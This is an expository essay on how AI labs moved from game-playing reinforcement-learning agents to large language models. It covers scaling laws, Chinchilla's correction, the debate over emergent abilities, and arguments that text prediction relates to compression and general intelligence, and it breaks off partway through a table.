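OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to and at least a few others had approved of. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) reports the model's results without any fine-tuning. In the Winograd Schema Challenge, a model has to use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, as in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." GPT-2 scored 70.7%, compared with the previous record of 63.7% and human scores above 92%. It could also translate, summarise and answer questions, though much worse than specialised systems. It sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and even on familiar subjects only about half of its samples were reasonable.

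OpenAI expected performance to improve further with more computation and data, because tasks like translation are part of predicting text in general. It published this prediction fifteen months before GPT-3, so the prediction was not based on GPT-3's results.

GPT-3 was over a hundred times larger than GPT-2. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes giving it tasks only through text and relying on in-context learning, usually from a few worked examples. The AI Index (2021), an annual report on the field, says this ability was mostly absent in GPT-2. Across 42 tests, average accuracy rose with model size, and it rose faster when the prompt contained several examples. GPT-3 beat specially trained systems on some tasks but not on others, such as SuperGLUE, a set of hard language-understanding tests. Some scores were also doubtful because the training data, which included so much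 of the web, may have contained the test questions.

In 2016, OpenAI had complained that nobody could explain a new board game to AlphaGo and then play it. People could explain a new game to GPT-3, though it would probably have played badly. They could also explain any other task that fitted into a page or two of text, which had not been possible with any earlier agent.

### What happened to games and robots at OpenAI

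Meanwhile, OpenAI continued working on Dota 2 and retired its agent from competition in April 2019, two months after announcing GPT-2. Its robotics team used much of the same RL software to train a robot hand in simulation. In October 2019 the real hand solved a Rubik's Cube, though it succeeded in only about 20% of attempts on the hardest scrambles. In 2021 Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who had led the team, confirmed that OpenAI had disbanded it and cited a shortage of data as a main reason.

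The language models benefited from the game project in ways the GPT papers do not describe. In 2026, OpenAI's founders testified in a trial over Elon Musk's claim that the company had betrayed its charitable mission. Lopatto and Lawler (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, quote Greg Brockman on the first Dota agent. By his account, it started on 16 processor cores, and each week the team doubled the number of cores and the agent became twice as good. He said he had expected the improvement to taper off, but it never did.

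*Could anything but profit steer AI?* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that a victory over a top player in Seattle in 2017 also started the argument about money. Sam Altman testified that Musk responded to the win by saying they needed far more capital. Ilya Sutskever told the jury that the win began the discussion about a for-profit company, because "to make progress in AI, you need a big computer".

OpenAI had an interest in presenting its change of structure as a technical necessity, but Musk, later its opponent in court, had made much the same argument in 2018. He emailed the other founders that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that the work needed billions a year. Both sides therefore believed that the work required enormous computers before results from any language model supported that belief.

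Training GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation, less than five times as much as OpenAI Five. The number of parameters grew 1,500-fold in the two years from GPT-1 to GPT-3. In Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023), Sutskever said this growth was possible because organisations already had large data centres but were not using them for single training runs, so someone only had to decide to reallocate them.

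### DeepMind, Google and Anthropic

DeepMind kept its focus on agents for longer. In 2021 David Silver, who had led the work on AlphaGo, and three colleagues argued in *Reward Is Enough* that maximising reward could in principle produce every ability associated with intelligence, including language. DeepMind also introduced its first XLand agents that year. In December, though, it announced a language model called Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, more than GPT-3. Tests on 152 tasks showed that greater size helped a lot with reading comprehension and fact-checking, but much less with logic and mathematics.

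DeepMind's Gato, from May 2022, combined the two approaches. It was a transformer with 1.2 billion parameters that treated words, images, button presses and the movements of a robot arm as tokens. Like a language model, it learned by predicting the next token, in this case in recordings of skilled behaviour, many of which came from RL agents that could each do one task. With a single set of weights, Gato could play Atari games, caption images, chat, and stack blocks with a real arm. It reached at least half of the expert's score on more than 450 of 604 control tasks.

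Besides DeepMind, Google had a second AI laboratory, Google Brain, and some of its researchers had helped to invent the transformer. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged the two laboratories into Google DeepMind, led by DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis. In June, Hassabis told *Wired* that the laboratory's forthcoming Gemini models would combine the strengths of systems like AlphaGo with the language abilities of large models. He presented the move to LLMs as a way to continue DeepMind's earlier work. Google DeepMind released Gemini, a family of models for text, images and sound, that December.

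Dario Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Sam McCandlish and others who had worked on GPT-3 left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. The company built language models from the start rather than beginning with games.

### What the participants remember

Amodei says he had the general idea well before GPT-3. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he describes an internal document from his time at OpenAI called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". Its thesis was that progress depends on a few ingredients and hardly at all on clever new methods. He remembers seven ingredients: computing power, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at any scale, and two that help keep the arithmetic stable in a very large network.

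Amodei's dates don't quite fit together. He places the document in 2017 but adds that GPT-1 had just come out, and OpenAI's *Improving language understanding with unsupervised learning* (2018), the post that announced GPT-1, is dated 11 June. Perhaps he wrote the document in 2017 while Alec Radford was working on the model, or perhaps in the second half of 2018. He also recalls that Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" came out a couple of years later. Sutton published it in March 2019, which fits 2017 better, but this evidence also relies on Amodei's memory. A dated copy of the document would show when he wrote it.

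If the document is from 2017, Amodei was forecasting from game-playing agents and results like the sentiment neuron. If it is from late 2018, he already knew that pre-training had helped GPT-1 across a wide range of tasks, which makes the forecast less bold. Whichever date is right, the list doesn't favour text over games. Amodei says the document was not specifically about language models, and he counts RL's reward among the objectives that work at any scale. He also recalls that in 2019 he gave the idea only about even odds.

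"The Bitter Lesson" is similarly neutral. Sutton, a founder of RL, reviewed seventy years of AI and concluded that search and learning, which make use of growing computing power, had repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. His cases included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Many people have since read the essay as a manifesto for LLMs, though Sutton himself became a critic of them. Amodei calls the essay's hypothesis basically the same as his own.

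In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), Altman names three foundational results from 2017: the Dota agent, the sentiment neuron, and RL from human preferences. He writes that OpenAI knew it had to scale up all three. His account matches the record in one important respect, by putting the game-playing agent and the language model side by side. But he also says that the sentiment network "undeniably" learned meaning and not just grammar, while the original post was far more tentative. The plan probably looks clearer to him now than it did to anyone in 2017.

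In Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy calls the whole period of RL on games "a misstep" that OpenAI shared with the rest of the field. He says he always doubted that games would lead to a system that could do work like an accountant's. He thinks researchers tried to build complete agents too early, before they had a network with good internal representations. Pre-training on text now provides such networks, and today's computer-using agents are built on them. Karpathy had first-hand experience of the problem from *Universe*, but he left for Tesla in 2017 and did not see the change to language models from inside OpenAI.

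He is right about the order in which things worked, but "misstep" is too strong because LLMs still depend on methods from the games period. In June 2017, researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, Shane Legg and Amodei, published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. This was RL from human feedback, except that people compared short clips of an agent playing an Atari game or moving a simulated robot. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip this way, without anyone defining a good backflip mathematically.

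In 2022, OpenAI used the same procedure to train GPT-3 to follow instructions, because a helpful answer, like a good backflip, is hard to define. This time people compared written answers instead of clips. The reinforcement learning algorithm was PPO, which had also trained OpenAI Five. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which built on this work, that November.

### Why text displaced games

Amodei attributes generalisation to broad training data. He says that GPT-1 learned from a narrow range of books and did not generalise well, and that generalisation began with GPT-2, which learned from all kinds of web pages. He remembers giving a model a list of house sizes and prices it had never seen and watching it continue the pattern, though not very accurately.

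Breadth of training data surely mattered. The sentiment network did badly outside reviews, and the CoinRun agents failed on new levels until they had trained on thousands of them. But GPT-2 had both more varied text and more than ten times as many parameters as GPT-1, so comparing the two models cannot separate the effects of breadth and size. OpenAI trained smaller versions of GPT-2 on the same web pages, and they did worse, so breadth alone was not enough. GPT-1 also generalised better than Amodei suggests, as long as it could train on some examples of the new task.

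Karpathy's explanation, that pre-training produces reusable representations, has the best experimental support. Pre-training raised GPT-1's average score by about 15 points on tasks that had little to do with novels. Game-playing agents showed no comparable transfer, since the practice that helped PPO in *Sonic* came from other levels of the same games. The two explanations complement each other, because pre-training gives a network reusable knowledge and the variety of the text determines how widely the network can apply it.

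Predictable gains from scale are a weaker reason to prefer text to games. Early in 2020, OpenAI's researchers published formulas for how a language model's loss falls with its size, data and computation, which must have made it easier to approve a project as expensive as GPT-3. But if Brockman remembers correctly, more computation had improved the Dota agent just as reliably. Text had the advantage that a bigger language model got better at dozens of tasks at once, while a bigger training run for OpenAI Five only produced a better Dota player.

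In a podcast with Greenberg, *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022), Sutskever named three obstacles to building GPT-3 five years earlier: computing power, a suitable network design, and the belief that it would work. He estimated that recurrent networks could use about a hundred words at most, whereas GPT-3 could use two thousand. He thought belief was a major part of the advance, because researchers who work with a system every day are so aware of its limitations that they underestimate what a larger version could do. This helps explain why OpenAI moved first, since its staff had seen the Dota agent keep improving past the point where they expected it to stop.

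Commercial products came later than the research decisions. OpenAI listed writing assistants and dialogue agents among the likely uses of GPT-2, but it initially withheld the full model for fear of misuse. It did not sell access to a language model until June 2020, after it had trained GPT-3. But OpenAI needed money before then. Sutskever told his audience at Stanford that large neural networks need expensive data centres, and that it is hard to persuade people to donate that much to a non-profit. OpenAI therefore created a capped-profit company in 2019, and investors in such a company eventually expect it to have something to sell. Language models, unlike a Dota-playing agent, could become products for almost any office.

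Commercial pressure was probably decisive for Google. DeepMind had Gopher by the end of 2021 but still divided its efforts between language and agents. Google reorganised its laboratories only after ChatGPT had become popular and a possible threat to its search engine. Research results better explain why OpenAI changed direction, while competition better explains how quickly the rest of the industry followed.

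### Did the change delay AGI?

François Chollet, the creator of the ARC puzzles, estimated on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. His reasons were that the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their best research and that LLMs had drawn attention and money away from every other approach.

OpenAI had described in detail how it built GPT-3, but in 2023 it did not disclose the size or training data of GPT-4. According to a Stanford eCorner transcript from that April, Sutskever conceded that competition was the current reason for secrecy, though he expected safety to become the main one as models grew more capable. Researchers outside the companies could no longer check or build on the most advanced work, which slows any field.

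The second is harder to judge, since nobody can know what the same people would have achieved without LLMs. DeepMind kept funding research on agents until at least 2023, with some of the best researchers and large computers, and neither XLand nor its successors led to a system that could do office work. LLMs also attracted investment that would not otherwise have gone into AI, some of which has funded research on other methods. But if most of the talent and chips went to LLMs, the lack of rivals is only weak evidence that other methods could not have worked.

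Chollet's estimate of five to ten years assumes that some neglected approach would have overtaken LLMs with more support. He favors combining neural networks with a search over short programs. That approach had done well on puzzles like the ones he designed, but when he made the estimate it had produced no system with as wide a range of abilities as GPT-3.

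## Scaling laws: what could be predicted from size, data and compute

In January 2020, OpenAI researchers published scaling laws, which are formulas for estimating a language model's loss before training it. Each formula predicts loss from the model's number of parameters, the amount of training text, or the compute, meaning the total arithmetic done in training. Scaling laws are the most exact evidence for the scaling hypothesis, but they predict only loss, and nobody has an equally good formula for what a model with a given loss will be able to do.

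### The first power laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. They then measured each model's loss on pages they had kept out of training. When the model had plenty of data and training time, its loss followed a power law in the number of parameters, $N$:

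$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8 \times 10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

This gives a loss of 2.83 for 100 million parameters, 2.38 for a billion, and 1.99 for ten billion. Each tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the loss by 0.84, so the points form a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by only about 5%, and halving the loss takes roughly 9,000 times as many parameters. The team found similar laws for data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for compute, with an exponent of 0.050, which means that halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute.

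The shape of the network hardly affected the loss. A transformer with six very wide layers had a loss within 3% of that of GPT-2's design, which has 48 narrower layers. The models also had a higher loss on books and Wikipedia than on web pages, but by a roughly constant amount, so improvement on one kind of text carried over to the others. Both findings support the scaling hypothesis, at least for loss in transformers. The trends showed no sign of ending, though Kaplan and colleagues noted that they would have to flatten before the loss reached zero.

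"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also used the laws to work out how to spend a fixed compute budget. It recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model and stopping training long before the model had learned all it could. With ten times the compute, a laboratory should make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on 1.8 times as much text. The industry roughly followed this advice for two years. GPT-3 and Gopher were each trained on about 300 billion tokens, and the 530-billion-parameter MT-NLG was trained on 270 billion.

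### Chinchilla's correction

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that these models were too big for the amount of text they had read. The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best balance in three ways:

1. They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
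2. They fixed nine compute budgets and varied the size of the model within each. A small model wasted the budget because it lacked capacity, and a large one because it saw too little text, so the loss traced a valley with the best size at the bottom.
3. They fitted one formula for loss to all the runs.

All three methods implied that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, each should grow about threefold.

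Kaplan and colleagues had reached a different answer partly because of how they handled the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. It usually starts high and falls during a run, and much of the final improvement comes as it falls. They used the same long schedule for all their models and treated the loss partway through a run as the result of a shorter run. The learning rate was still high at that point, so the loss was worse than a short run with a schedule matched to its length would have achieved. Most of their models were also much smaller than DeepMind's, and the best balance between model size and data shifts somewhat as models grow.

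The formula from the third method is

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The constant $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. The second term is the extra loss from a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from finite data.

DeepMind tested the result by training a new model, Chinchilla, with about as much compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Training takes roughly $6ND$ operations, which comes to $5.0 \times 10^{23}$ for Gopher and $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ for Chinchilla. Putting the two models into the formula gives:

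| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss of a perfect predictor | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Extra loss from finite size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Extra loss from finite data | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Gopher's size term was already close to zero, while its data term was still five times larger. Chinchilla was a smaller model trained on more data, which raised the size term slightly but lowered the data term by much more.

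A difference of 0.06 in loss is small, equivalent to guessing among 6.9 equally likely tokens instead of 7.3. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. Competitive forecasters had expected the best model to reach only 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year later. Chinchilla still did worse than Gopher in four subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics, and the formula could not have predicted which ones.

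The fitted constants later turned out to be slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of DeepMind's data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph and repeated the fit. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the exponents for publication had added to the error. Their version is

$$L(N,D) = 1.82 + \frac{482}{N^{0.348}} + \frac{2085}{D^{0.366}}$$

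The new constants give Gopher a loss of 2.00 and Chinchilla 1.97, which halves Chinchilla's predicted advantage. The practical advice still holds and is more consistent. The new constants imply about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla, whereas the original ones implied about 70, which contradicted DeepMind's other two methods. The estimate of how much room is left for improvement changed more, with Chinchilla's estimated gap from the loss of a perfect predictor falling from 0.25 to 0.16.

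The ratio of 20 minimises only the compute used for training. A smaller model uses less compute each time someone runs it, so a developer who expects heavy use has a reason to train a smaller model on more text than the ratio suggests.

*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to the smaller runs in DeepMind's own data and used it to predict the larger ones. The predictions were poor, and they got worse as the gap in compute widened. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that combines the two terms differently. Its error on the most distant predictions was about a sixth of the Chinchilla formula's when both were fitted to a limited selection of runs from one large collection, but the two formulas were about equally good when fitted to all the available runs. Loss falls smoothly with scale, but the exact curve is still uncertain,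 and extrapolating a thousandfold magnifies small errors in a fitted exponent.

### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

Scores on some tasks did not improve as smoothly as loss did. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. The paper collected dozens of examples. Versions of GPT-3 got almost no three-digit additions right until they reached 13 billion parameters, when the score jumped. On MMLU, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while those with 70 billion or more did far better.

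In the Word in Context test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at full size, and "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" suggested that the model's design or its next-token training might be to blame. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design and 540 billion parameters, later scored well above chance, so more scale was enough to fix what had looked like a flaw in the method. The same could be true of failures in today's models, although one case doesn't show that it usually is.

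If abilities appear without warning, a smooth loss curve tells developers little about what their next model will do. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability $p$. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole answer is right is $p^{10}$. Let $p$ rise by about ten percentage points at a time as models grow:

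| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 1 | 34.9% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90.4% |

The middle column falls steadily. The last column stays near zero for the first three models and then rises sharply, although nothing sudden happened in any of the models. On a 100-question test, the first model would probably score exactly zero, which would make the later jump look even sharper.

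Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden jumps in ability depend on how answers are scored, using GPT-3 models of four sizes on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. With all-or-nothing scoring, accuracy jumped as the models got larger. When they instead counted the wrong tokens in each answer, the same answers improved steadily with size. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model was right more often than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed cases of emergence appeared under one of two all-or-nothing measures.

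Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six of their tasks, the probability that models assigned to the right answer was already rising while their scores were still at chance. But they doubted that scoring explained everything, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where an answer is a single choice, so errors can't compound over many tokens.

Later results give them some support. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on MMLU and a Chinese counterpart, C-Eval, throughout training. It measured both accuracy and the probability of the correct choice, which can change gradually. Both stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain value and then began to rise. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), performance on some tasks, such as transliterating phonetic symbols,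 jumps even when graders give partial credit. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, but these include properties such as word length, which are very different from the ability to solve a problem.

The scoring explanation therefore works very well for arithmetic and other long answers, and less well for multiple-choice exams. The jumps still matter, because someone who needs a correct sum gains nothing from a model that gets eight digits out of ten right. A model can thus become useful quickly even if the underlying improvement is slow. By measuring partial success, researchers can often predict an ability before it appears. But for tasks with a threshold in the loss, they know where the threshold is only after some model has crossed it.

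### Has pre-training stopped paying off?

In November 2024, press reports claimed that OpenAI's next large model had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as its largest model yet. OpenAI reported that it solved 36.7% of problems from AIME, a hard school mathematics competition, while GPT-4o, its general-purpose model at the time, solved 9.3%. But o3-mini, a far cheaper model that OpenAI had trained with RL to reason at length, solved 87.3%. OpenAI charged fifteen to thirty times as much for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o and ended developers' access to it within months.

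People who thought that scaling had hit a wall cited GPT-4.5 as proof. It is better evidence that pre-training had become a poor way to buy mathematical ability than that the scaling law had failed. OpenAI did not publish the model's size, training data or loss, so nobody outside the company can compare it with a prediction. The law also predicts shrinking gains. Under the revised constants, each tenfold increase in well-balanced compute removes only about a third of the remaining avoidable loss:

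| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Predicted loss | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.97 | – |
| 10× | 1.92 | 0.05 |
| 100× | 1.89 | 0.04 |
| 1,000× | 1.86 | 0.02 |

A smaller improvement than last time, at ten times the price, is what the formula would lead anyone to expect.

Those figures assume that the supply of new text grows with the model. By Hoffmann and colleagues' first method, a model with one trillion parameters needs 21 trillion tokens and 221 times Gopher's compute, and one with ten trillion parameters needs 216 trillion tokens. In 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Training the larger model could therefore use up most of that stock. On the revised constants, even an infinitely large model trained on only Chinchilla's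 1.4 trillion tokens could not get below a loss of 1.89.

Developers can loosen the limit on training data by repeating text, generating it with other models, or selecting it more carefully. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work showing that the best number of tokens per parameter is lower when the data is of higher quality. DeepMind fitted its formula to training runs that used most of their text only once, so developers can't use it to predict how much any of these measures would help.

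Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling in Patel's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (an interview dated to 25 November in *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). He expects another age of research to follow, "just with big computers". Pre-training had suited companies because it was a low-risk investment, since more compute and data reliably gave a better model. But the data is finite, and he does not believe a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. More fundamentally, he objects that the models generalise far worse than people do.

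Many took this to mean that progress had stalled. Sutskever soon clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). In the interview he had also repeated a rumour that Google had found a way to get more out of pre-training for its Gemini models. He has reasons to favour the view that scaling is not enough, because his company's strategy depends on new research ideas, while companies with huge data centres have reasons to reject it.

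Dario Amodei, who runs one of those companies, told Patel in February 2026 that the pre-training scaling laws had "continued going" and that Anthropic was still getting gains from them, but he gave no figures. He also said that RL now scales in a similar way. He and Sutskever both expect more pre-training to produce better models, so they disagree less than the headlines suggested. Amodei accepts that it is a puzzle why models train on trillions of tokens when no person hears or reads trillions of words. Sutskever thinks this is the central problem, while Amodei guesses that it will not matter in practice, because a trained model learns quickly from what is in its prompt.

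Public measurements cannot settle the question. The 2026 work on better formulas uses research-sized training runs, and the leading laboratories do not publish the losses of their largest models. Measures of finished products, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, have kept rising, but they combine the effects of pre-training, RL and everything else a developer adds. Outsiders can conclude only that nobody has published evidence of the loss curve breaking, and that two well-informed people with opposite commercial interests both say pre-training still helps.

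### What loss leaves out

Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss would be far from a forecast of general intelligence. Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens take little reasoning to predict. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a difficult step of reasoning, and a new model raises the probability of those tokens from 1% to 90%. This would be a major advance, but it would lower the average loss by only 0.0045, a reduction that a model could also achieve by predicting punctuation slightly better. The original formula predicts a difference more than ten times as large between Gopher and Chinchilla.

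No point on the loss scale corresponds to human ability either. Kaplan and colleagues warn that some of their constants have no fundamental meaning, because they depend on the vocabulary and how text is split into tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with the best possible prediction of a particular collection of text, which includes names and phone numbers that no amount of intelligence could guess. People predict text much less accurately than that, so a machine could be generally intelligent without reaching $E$.

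*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025) argues that scale alone is no longer the path to AGI. It uses a score of 90% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, as a stand-in for AGI, and draws a curve of accuracy against compute that flattens near 95%. But the curve applies an exponent of 0.34 to compute, when in DeepMind's formula that exponent applies to the number of parameters. Any exam score also has to flatten as it approaches 100%, whatever happens to the underlying abilities. Optimists who extend a rising curve to predict a date for AGI make the same kind of unsupported inference.

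Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, count scaling laws among the forecasting inputs with predictive value because they have been so regular. But *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) notes that it remains unclear why the loss of language models follows a power law, so no theory guarantees that the trend will continue.

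The laws also describe only training, when the weights are changing. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models are more sample-efficient during training, needing fewer tokens to reach a given loss. Chollet's measure concerns how efficiently a system learns an unfamiliar task, and two models with the same loss could differ greatly on it. The imagined system with frozen weights could have a very low loss and still retain nothing from a conversation after it ends.

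## Arguments from theory: can predicting text produce general intelligence?

A scaling law predicts how far a model's loss will fall, but not whether a model with low enough loss would be generally intelligent. Some researchers have tried to answer that question from first principles, by asking what a system must learn to predict text well and what it could never learn from predicting text.

The case for prediction has four steps:

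1. Predicting a text well is equivalent to compressing it well.
2. The best possible compression of a text captures whatever produced the text.
3. What produced human text includes human reasoning and the world people write about.
4. Training a large network on the text that exists will find enough of this in practice.

A theorem links prediction and compression. Most of the dispute is about whether training finds the right things in practice, which is still a conjecture.

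### Prediction as compression

Suppose a sender and a receiver share the same LLM and both already have the word "The". The sender wants to transmit the rest of "The ferry leaves at noon" in as few bits as possible. A method called arithmetic coding starts with the line from 0 to 1 and gives each possible next word a slice as wide as its probability. With the invented probabilities used earlier, "ferry" gets a slice 0.01 wide. Within that slice, "leaves" gets a fifth, "at" gets half of that fifth, and "noon" gets a twentieth of that half, so the final slice is 0.00005 wide. The sender transmits a binary number inside the final slice, and the receiver uses the same model to draw the same slices and read off the words.

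A narrower slice takes more binary digits to pin down. The ideal length of the message is

$$-\sum_t \log_2 p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}) = 6.64 + 2.32 + 1.00 + 4.32 \approx 14.3 \text{ bits}$$

Arithmetic coding needs at most 16 bits for these words, while storing the 20 characters at the usual 8 bits each takes 160. The model's total loss on the words, measured in bits, is the sum of their negative base-2 log probabilities. If training raises the probability of "noon" from 0.05 to 0.10, the message becomes exactly one bit shorter. Reducing an LLM's loss therefore also makes it a better compressor.

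Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, used language models this way on a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, grey image patches and recorded speech. The figures are the compressed size as a percentage of the original:

| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip, a general tool | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| PNG, for images | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
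| FLAC, for sound | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Transformer with 3.2 million parameters, trained only on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 |

Chinchilla, which DeepMind had trained mainly on text, did better still, compressing images to 43.4% of their original size and speech to 16.4%. The small transformer more than doubled the size of the same files. Large models with broad training had evidently learned ways of finding patterns that also worked outside text.

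These figures leave out the model itself, which the receiver also needs. Llama 2's weights take up 14 gigabytes, so one gigabyte of Wikipedia compressed this way, with the model included, takes up about 14 times as much space as the original. Any measure of understanding based on compression has to count the weights, because otherwise a model could "compress" a text by memorising it. A fairer method is for sender and receiver to train identical networks from the same starting point as the text arrives, so that they need to share only the training program. Delétang and colleagues did not do this because it would have taken too much computation.

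Memorisation is much less of a worry across the full training text. Patel calculated that the weights of Llama 3 70B hold about 0.07 bits per token of its 15-trillion-token training text. The model can recite some passages, but it can't have stored most of the text word for word.

The idea that compression measures intelligence is older than LLMs. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) traces it through a 1999 proposal to use text compression as an intelligence test and the 2006 Hutter Prize for compressing Wikipedia. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) found that models' average benchmark scores rise almost linearly with how well they compress text. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) found a logarithmic relationship for programming. Both findings are correlations among models that differ in size and training, and either difference could improve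 compression and test scores separately.

### What good compression requires

There are 810,000 sums of two three-digit numbers. A table of their answers takes about 1.1 megabytes, while a program that adds column by column takes a few hundred bytes. If a text contains every sum, its shortest description includes the program. If it contains only 50 sums, writing out the answers takes about 70 bytes, fewer than the program takes. Learning addition therefore improves compression only when the text contains enough examples.

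For an ideal predictor, theorists can prove something much more general. Ray Solomonoff's predictor, $S$, averages the predictions of all possible programs and gives shorter programs more weight, as Legg and Hutter later did with environments. For any program $q$ that is $\ell(q)$ bits long, and any text $x$,

$$-\log_2 S(x) \le -\log_2 q(x) + \ell(q)$$

If a 10,000-bit program describes the process behind a text, Solomonoff's predictor needs at most 10,000 more bits than that program to encode the text, however long the text is. Over a million tokens, that is at most a hundredth of a bit per token. But no computer can run this predictor, and nobody has proved a comparable result for a transformer of practical size.

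Ilya Sutskever makes the argument without the mathematics. While he was OpenAI's chief scientist, he told Patel that "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality". People's thoughts, feelings and ideas shape what they write, so he expects a good enough predictor to infer them too. He has also used compression to explain why a model can learn from unlabelled data, as *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024) notes. A compressor that handles two collections of text together can store their common patterns just once. This fits OpenAI's sentiment network, which learned from product reviews and could then classify film reviews.

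Patel objected that a model that learns to predict people can at best match them. Sutskever answered that one could ask the model what a person with great insight and wisdom would do. Even if no such person exists, he argued, a model that knows how people's characteristics affect their behaviour could extrapolate to what they would do. He claimed this would work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

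Even without extrapolation, a model can be more accurate than the people it imitates. Suppose 60% of writers answer a question correctly and the rest make many different mistakes. A model that has learned those frequencies and always picks the most probable answer is right every time. This works only when the most common answer is correct, so it can't produce a discovery that contradicts what most people believe. Sutskever's extrapolation might produce one, but he gave no reason to expect the model's guess about an imaginary genius to be accurate.

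### The scaling hypothesis

The fullest argument that training will succeed in practice is *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay that the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen published after GPT-3 appeared in 2020. The strong form of the hypothesis is that once researchers have a design that scales, such as the transformer, they need only train larger networks on more varied data, and sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on everything at once. Gwern attributes a weaker form to DeepMind at the time, which expected that it would need great computing power but would also have to invent the parts of a mind one by one.

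Gwern describes pre-training as a sequence in which the model learns easy regularities first and has to learn harder ones to improve further:

| Loss (bits per character) | What the model has learned by then |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing |
| About 5 | How often letters and spaces occur |
| 3–4 | Spelling and punctuation |
| Under 3 | Which words tend to occur together |
| About 2 | Enough word order for sentences to start making sense |
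| 1–2 | Enough to sound human for a few sentences |

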